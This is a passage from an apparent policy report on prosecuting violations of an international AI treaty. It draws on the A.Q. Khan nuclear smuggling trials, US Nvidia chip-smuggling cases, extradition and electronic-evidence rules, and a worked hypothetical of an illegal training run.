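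A second trial, in Stuttgart, ended with a plea bargain in October 2008. The court sentenced Lerch to five and a half years, but credit for time in custody and a reduction for the long delay meant he would probably not return to prison. He also paid 3.5 million euros, an eighth of the sum Tahir had alleged. *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), an American consulate's cable republished by Scoop, reports a prosecutor's explanation for the settlement. Germany had made 15 requests for foreign help, and only those to Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had received a proper response. The United States and Britain had answered partly or not at all, although their intelligence had helped to expose the network. South Africa's refusal did the most damage, because investigators thought much of the evidence was there.

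In Switzerland the government itself destroyed evidence. Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco had made centrifuge parts for the network, and in June 2003 they signed a $1 million contract with a front company for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Swiss began a criminal investigation the following year. In November 2007 the cabinet ordered the destruction of the seized files, about 900,000 of them according to Albright and Rietz. The cabinet justified the order on grounds of international security, and the files reportedly included warhead designs, according to Swissinfo. Albright and Rietz think the cabinet also wanted to hide the link to the CIA and hoped the case would collapse.

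The prosecution survived because investigators had shared evidence with other governments and the IAEA, and the cabinet's order did not reach those copies. *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, 2011) confirms that a magistrate recovered some of the files, while others were lost for good. In September 2012 the three men pleaded guilty. The sons' prison terms matched the time they had already spent in custody, and the father received probation.

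The judges thought these penalties too light but accepted them, because the missing evidence might have caused a full trial to collapse. They also criticised the United States for not providing legal assistance. They did not accept the family's work for the CIA as an important reason for leniency, because the Tinners would not explain what it had achieved.

A government prosecuting an AI case could face a dilemma like the Swiss cabinet's. A seized model may be as dangerous to keep as a warhead design, and it can be copied in minutes. But if police destroy the model, the defence can argue that nobody can check how large it was. The treaty could require a court to seal one copy, let experts from both sides examine it under guard, and record the results before anyone destroys the other copies.

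### Chip smuggling prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought several criminal cases over AI chips since 2025. The smuggling estimates given earlier suggest that these cases cover only part of the trade. The table shows the status of each case when the Justice Department announced it.

| Case | Allegation | Status when announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Southern California, August 2025 | Two people shipped Nvidia chips, including H100s, towards China without licences | Charged |
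| Houston, December 2025 | A company and its owner exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Both had pleaded guilty; two other men faced charges |
| New York, March and December 2026 | A group conspired to divert Nvidia servers in a $2.5 billion case | Charged; a further defendant added in December |
| San Gabriel Valley, California, October 2026 | A company owner smuggled more than $300 million of servers | Arrested on three counts |

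The New York case has grown the most. The U.S. Department of Justice added Shuwei Shao to the case it began in March against Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the three diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company, and its customers. Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026) reports that Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

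Most of the evidence that prosecutors have described comes from ordinary business activity. In the California case of August 2025, investigators cited export records, payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, and messages on seized phones. In Houston, they traced more than $50 million in transfers from China. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that court records describe relabelled goods, apparently legitimate companies and transit points in Southeast Asia. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that the man arrested in October allegedly used false paperwork to send servers through Malaysia and Singapore.

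None of this shows whether an intelligence service supplied the first lead. The head of the FBI's counterintelligence division helped announce the December charges, so intelligence work may well have contributed. When a defendant pleads guilty, as in Houston, no defence lawyer tests in open court how the investigation started.

Foreign help is equally hard to see. The officials who announced the December charges were all American. Singapore separately charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. It said it had acted on an anonymous tip and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, so its prosecutors used its existing fraud law.

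These cases would be a good model for an AI treaty in one respect. Prosecutors have to prove that a smuggler knowingly exported controlled chips without a licence, but not what anyone did with the chips afterwards, which would be much harder to find out if they were in a data centre in China.

### What a treaty would have to add

Scher and colleagues cover criminal penalties in Article IX of the November agreement. Each member would create or empower an agency to penalise forbidden research, and would change its laws where necessary. The penalties must fit the severity of the violation and deter others. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and point to the fines and prison terms that the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set for disclosing nuclear secrets.

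Article IX leaves each member to define its own offence and set its own sentence. It covers only research, so members would need the same duty to criminalise forbidden training runs and unregistered clusters. The draft also restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence, and the treaty body can change the categories. A regulator could work with a rule this flexible, but a criminal law has to tell people in advance what is forbidden. A researcher could plausibly say that nobody had known the work would bring ASI materially closer.

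Narrower crimes would be easier to prove. Members could make it an offence to knowingly train a model above the limit without permission, to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared site, or to lie to a cloud provider about a large computing job. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to criminalise what it prohibits and to apply those laws to their citizens abroad. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, because one training run can involve several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

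Extradition also depends on matching offences, because a country will usually hand over a suspect only for something that is a crime under its own law too. Many countries also refuse extradition for political offences. Before Switzerland extradited Lerch in 2005, German prosecutors had to drop a treason charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market*. Some countries, including Brazil and China, do not extradite their native citizens. The treaty should therefore state that the crimes it defines are not political offences, and require a member that refuses extradition to consider prosecuting the suspect in its own courts.

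For electronic evidence, members could use the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Each party to the convention must run a contact point that answers urgent requests at any hour, and parties can ask one another to preserve electronic data, as under the older Budapest Convention. The new convention's rules on sharing electronic evidence apply to hacking and also to any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

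AI negotiators could use that definition simply by requiring each member to set a maximum sentence of four years or more for an illegal training run. Prosecutors could then request cloud records through this network without waiting for another to be built under the AI treaty. An offence punishable only by a fine would not qualify. Human rights groups have criticised the convention because a repressive government could use the same broad definition to pursue its critics. The AI treaty should therefore let a provider's government refuse requests that have no clear link to a listed offence.

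Even after a record is preserved, getting it to a court can take months. An American presidential review group found in 2013 that foreign requests for electronic records held in the United States took about ten months on average, so preservation orders would have to be renewable. Each provider should supply a signed statement that its copy is genuine and a hash that lets the defence check whether anyone has changed it. Germany's experience in the Lerch case suggests adding a deadline for replies to requests and a duty to explain any refusal.

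Anonymity can protect a whistleblower who sends a tip, but a witness needs a different kind of protection. The defence will normally question an engineer who testifies, and it can hardly test the engineer's honesty without knowing who they are. Courts can hide a witness's face from the public, close part of a hearing or order lawyers not to reveal a name. The Lubanga trial stopped for a second time in July 2010 after the prosecution defied an order to give the defence an intermediary's name, arguing that the person did not yet have protection. Treaty members should pay for relocation early enough that no prosecutor has to choose between disobeying a judge and endangering a witness.

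### Officials acting for a state

Shared intelligence helps prosecutors mainly against private groups. If a government orders a forbidden training run, its own police will not investigate, and the people who ran it may have broken no domestic law. The government also controls the data centre, the records and most of the witnesses.

Foreign courts may also be unable to try officials, either because they have immunity or because their government does not hand them over. International law protects serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers from criminal trial abroad. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2002, ordering Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister. Lower officials generally have immunity for acts they carried out on behalf of the state, with disputed exceptions for the gravest international crimes. In 2014 the United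 States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but China did not hand them over.

Governments may also refuse to prosecute a friendly state's agents. In 2007 the Swiss government declined to authorise charges over the Tinners' possible work for foreign intelligence services, because the offences were political. Albright and Rietz report that American officials had pressed Switzerland not to prosecute the CIA's agents. It can also be unclear whether somebody acted for a state. Khan first admitted guilt and later said he had followed Pakistani government orders, a claim Albright and Rietz consider hardly credible.

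Scher and colleagues suggest that members could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth" as a crime against humanity. The ICC tries such crimes, and its statute does not recognise official immunity. But neither the United States nor China belongs to the court, and its members would have to agree to amend the statute. For the foreseeable future, sanctions against the state and its officials are a more realistic response than a trial.

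### From an alert to a charge

Suppose the Brazilian company that rents 500 H100s from each of four cloud providers is three days into its training run on 6 March, when Australian intelligence intercepts a message between two of the company's engineers about the cluster in Ireland. Australia sends the treaty body a report under originator control. Brazil and Ireland have both made unauthorised training above 10²⁴ FLOP a crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

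| Step | What the authorities need | Where originator control could stop the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The treaty body alerts Ireland and Brazil | The provider's name, the account and the dates | Australia refuses to release even these details |
| Ireland asks the provider to preserve its logs | The account to preserve | Nowhere, once Australia has approved the alert |
| Brazil asks an Irish court for the records | Grounds for suspecting a crime | The message is the only ground, and Australia will not let the judge see it |
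| Brazilian police search the company | A warrant based on the Irish records | Nowhere, if those records are sufficient |
| Brazil charges the company and its managers | A file the defence can inspect | Australia withholds a passage that helps a defendant |

Australia could remove the first obstacle by writing two versions of its report, a secret one and a short one that the treaty body may pass on at once. The short version might contain only an account number and a request to preserve the logs. The second obstacle is smaller if Irish law requires providers to report large jobs that resemble training. The provider's report would then give the judge a reason to order disclosure, so the court would not need the message.

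The search could also settle the main weakness in the evidence, which is how much computation took place. Billing records give about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP only if the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed. Suppose police find a training log showing a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers that processed 2.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per number per token,

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

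The result no longer depends on a guess about the chips' speed. An employee of each provider can confirm the billing records, and a cooperating engineer can explain the log.

The last and most serious obstacle is that prosecutors may not see evidence that helps the defendant. The intercepted message might also contain the sentence "the boss still thinks the regulator approved this", which suggests that the chief executive did not knowingly break the law. If Brazilian prosecutors have the full message, they must disclose that sentence or ask a judge what to do. But if they received only the short version, they may not know the sentence exists, and an innocent person could go to prison.

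The treaty could therefore require any service whose report starts a criminal case to search its file for material that helps the accused, and to let a judge in the prosecuting country check the result. Some services would send fewer reports on those terms. They could still mark a report as unsuitable for criminal use, leaving the treaty body to act on it through inspections. In this case, Australia might let the judge read the message but refuse to release the sentence. Brazil could then drop the charge against the chief executive and continue against the engineers who had hidden the run, if the judge was satisfied that their trial would still be fair.
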